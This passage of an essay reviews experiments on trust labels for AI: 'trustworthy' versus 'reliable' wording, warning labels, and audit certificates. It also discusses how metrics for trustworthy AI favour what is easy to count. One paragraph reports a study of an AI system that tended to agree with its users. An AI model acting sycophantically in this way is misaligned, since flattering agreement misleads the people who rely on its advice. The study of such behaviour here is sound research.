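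*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, reports mixed results from earlier experiments. Some found that seals on shopping websites increased trust, while others found that labels, including those on AI, had no effect. One suggested explanation is that a label helps only if people distrust the product to begin with.

The wording of a label may matter less than philosophers think. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for AI that helps drivers. Half read about "trustworthy AI" and half about "reliable AI", each with a definition attributed to experts. All the participants then judged three stories about AI that plans a route, parks a car or helps to steer it.

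The two groups blamed the AI almost equally, with averages of 3.50 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable" on a five-point scale. Their confidence in driving with it did not differ significantly either. In a later questionnaire, the "trustworthy" group rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent. The difference in perceived benevolence is striking because Ryan's preferred term, "reliable AI", leaves out goodwill.

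It may also be a coincidence. Dorsch and Deroy tested thirteen outcomes and found differences in two. If the word made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least two such results would still be roughly one in seven. They had also predicted that "trustworthy" would lower the rating for benevolence. Since nobody saw a version with neither word, the experiment can't show whether both labels increase trust equally or neither does.

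Labels can also change what people say about a system more than what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) studied 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to agree with its users. Participants saw either no label or one of three warnings. A warning about the system's tendency to agree lowered their moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations. This effect is small. A random person who saw the warning would have about a 55% chance of trusting the system less than a random person who did not see it. The warnings did little to change how much the system's advice influenced people.

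People may react differently to a quality mark than to a warning, but the experiment is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask only whether a label would increase trust. Hospital staff might say that a certificate impresses them and then check the triage program as often as before. They might also stop checking it without noticing that the certificate was the reason.

None of these experiments settles whether readers take a narrow certificate as general approval. Interviews by Scharowski and colleagues suggest that people make some distinctions, since a label eased their worries about data more than their worries about performance. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) likewise separated trust in AI in general from trust in a label's information about a model's performance. But people who think carefully about labels in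 an interview may not do so when buying something.

Food labels give more direct evidence of the mistake. In 2010 Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz reported that students thought "organic" biscuits contained fewer calories than ordinary ones, though the word describes only how farmers grew the ingredients. Researchers could easily run a similar experiment on AI by telling half the participants that a triage program has passed a data protection audit, then asking everyone how many urgent patients they think it misses. If the first group guessed a lower number, they would have taken the audit as evidence of accuracy, which it did not cover.

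### Keeping what is easy to count

The remaining objection is that people who turn a value into measurements keep the parts that are easy to count and forget the rest. In *Ethical AI Governance*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) reviewed 34 papers on how to evaluate trustworthy AI. They found that automatic methods were most developed for fairness and that many other aspects had no metrics. Their larger review, *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists established metrics for fairness but mainly "starting points" for the HLEG's other six requirements.

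Even a well-developed metric may not measure what people care about. Developers told researchers that they found it hard to translate concerns about fairness into numbers that software could check. Patients who speak through an interpreter might object as much to how staff treat them as to the program's error rate, but only the error rate is likely to appear in a score.

Only one indicator in the VDE scheme has numerical limits for its grades. It comes under fairness and measures the share of renewable energy in the data centres where developers build the system. Less than 20% earns a G, and an A requires at least 99% and a positive effect on the climate.

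A defender can reply that it is at least possible to fail a partial criterion. A developer whose data centre runs on coal cannot get an A on that indicator by writing well about sustainability. But the HLEG's much broader requirement of "societal and environmental well-being" is almost impossible to fail. Critics of an incomplete measure should therefore say what they would use instead, since the usual alternative is a general word that leaves out even more.

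The reply is convincing as long as nobody mistakes a measure of one part of trustworthiness for a measure of the whole. Companies put their effort into what others measure, so a score for bias in predictions may draw attention away from problems without a score. Labels can also draw attention to neglected problems. Those used in Fischer and colleagues' interviews led the interviewees to give more weight to sustainability, which few tools in the OECD catalogue cover.
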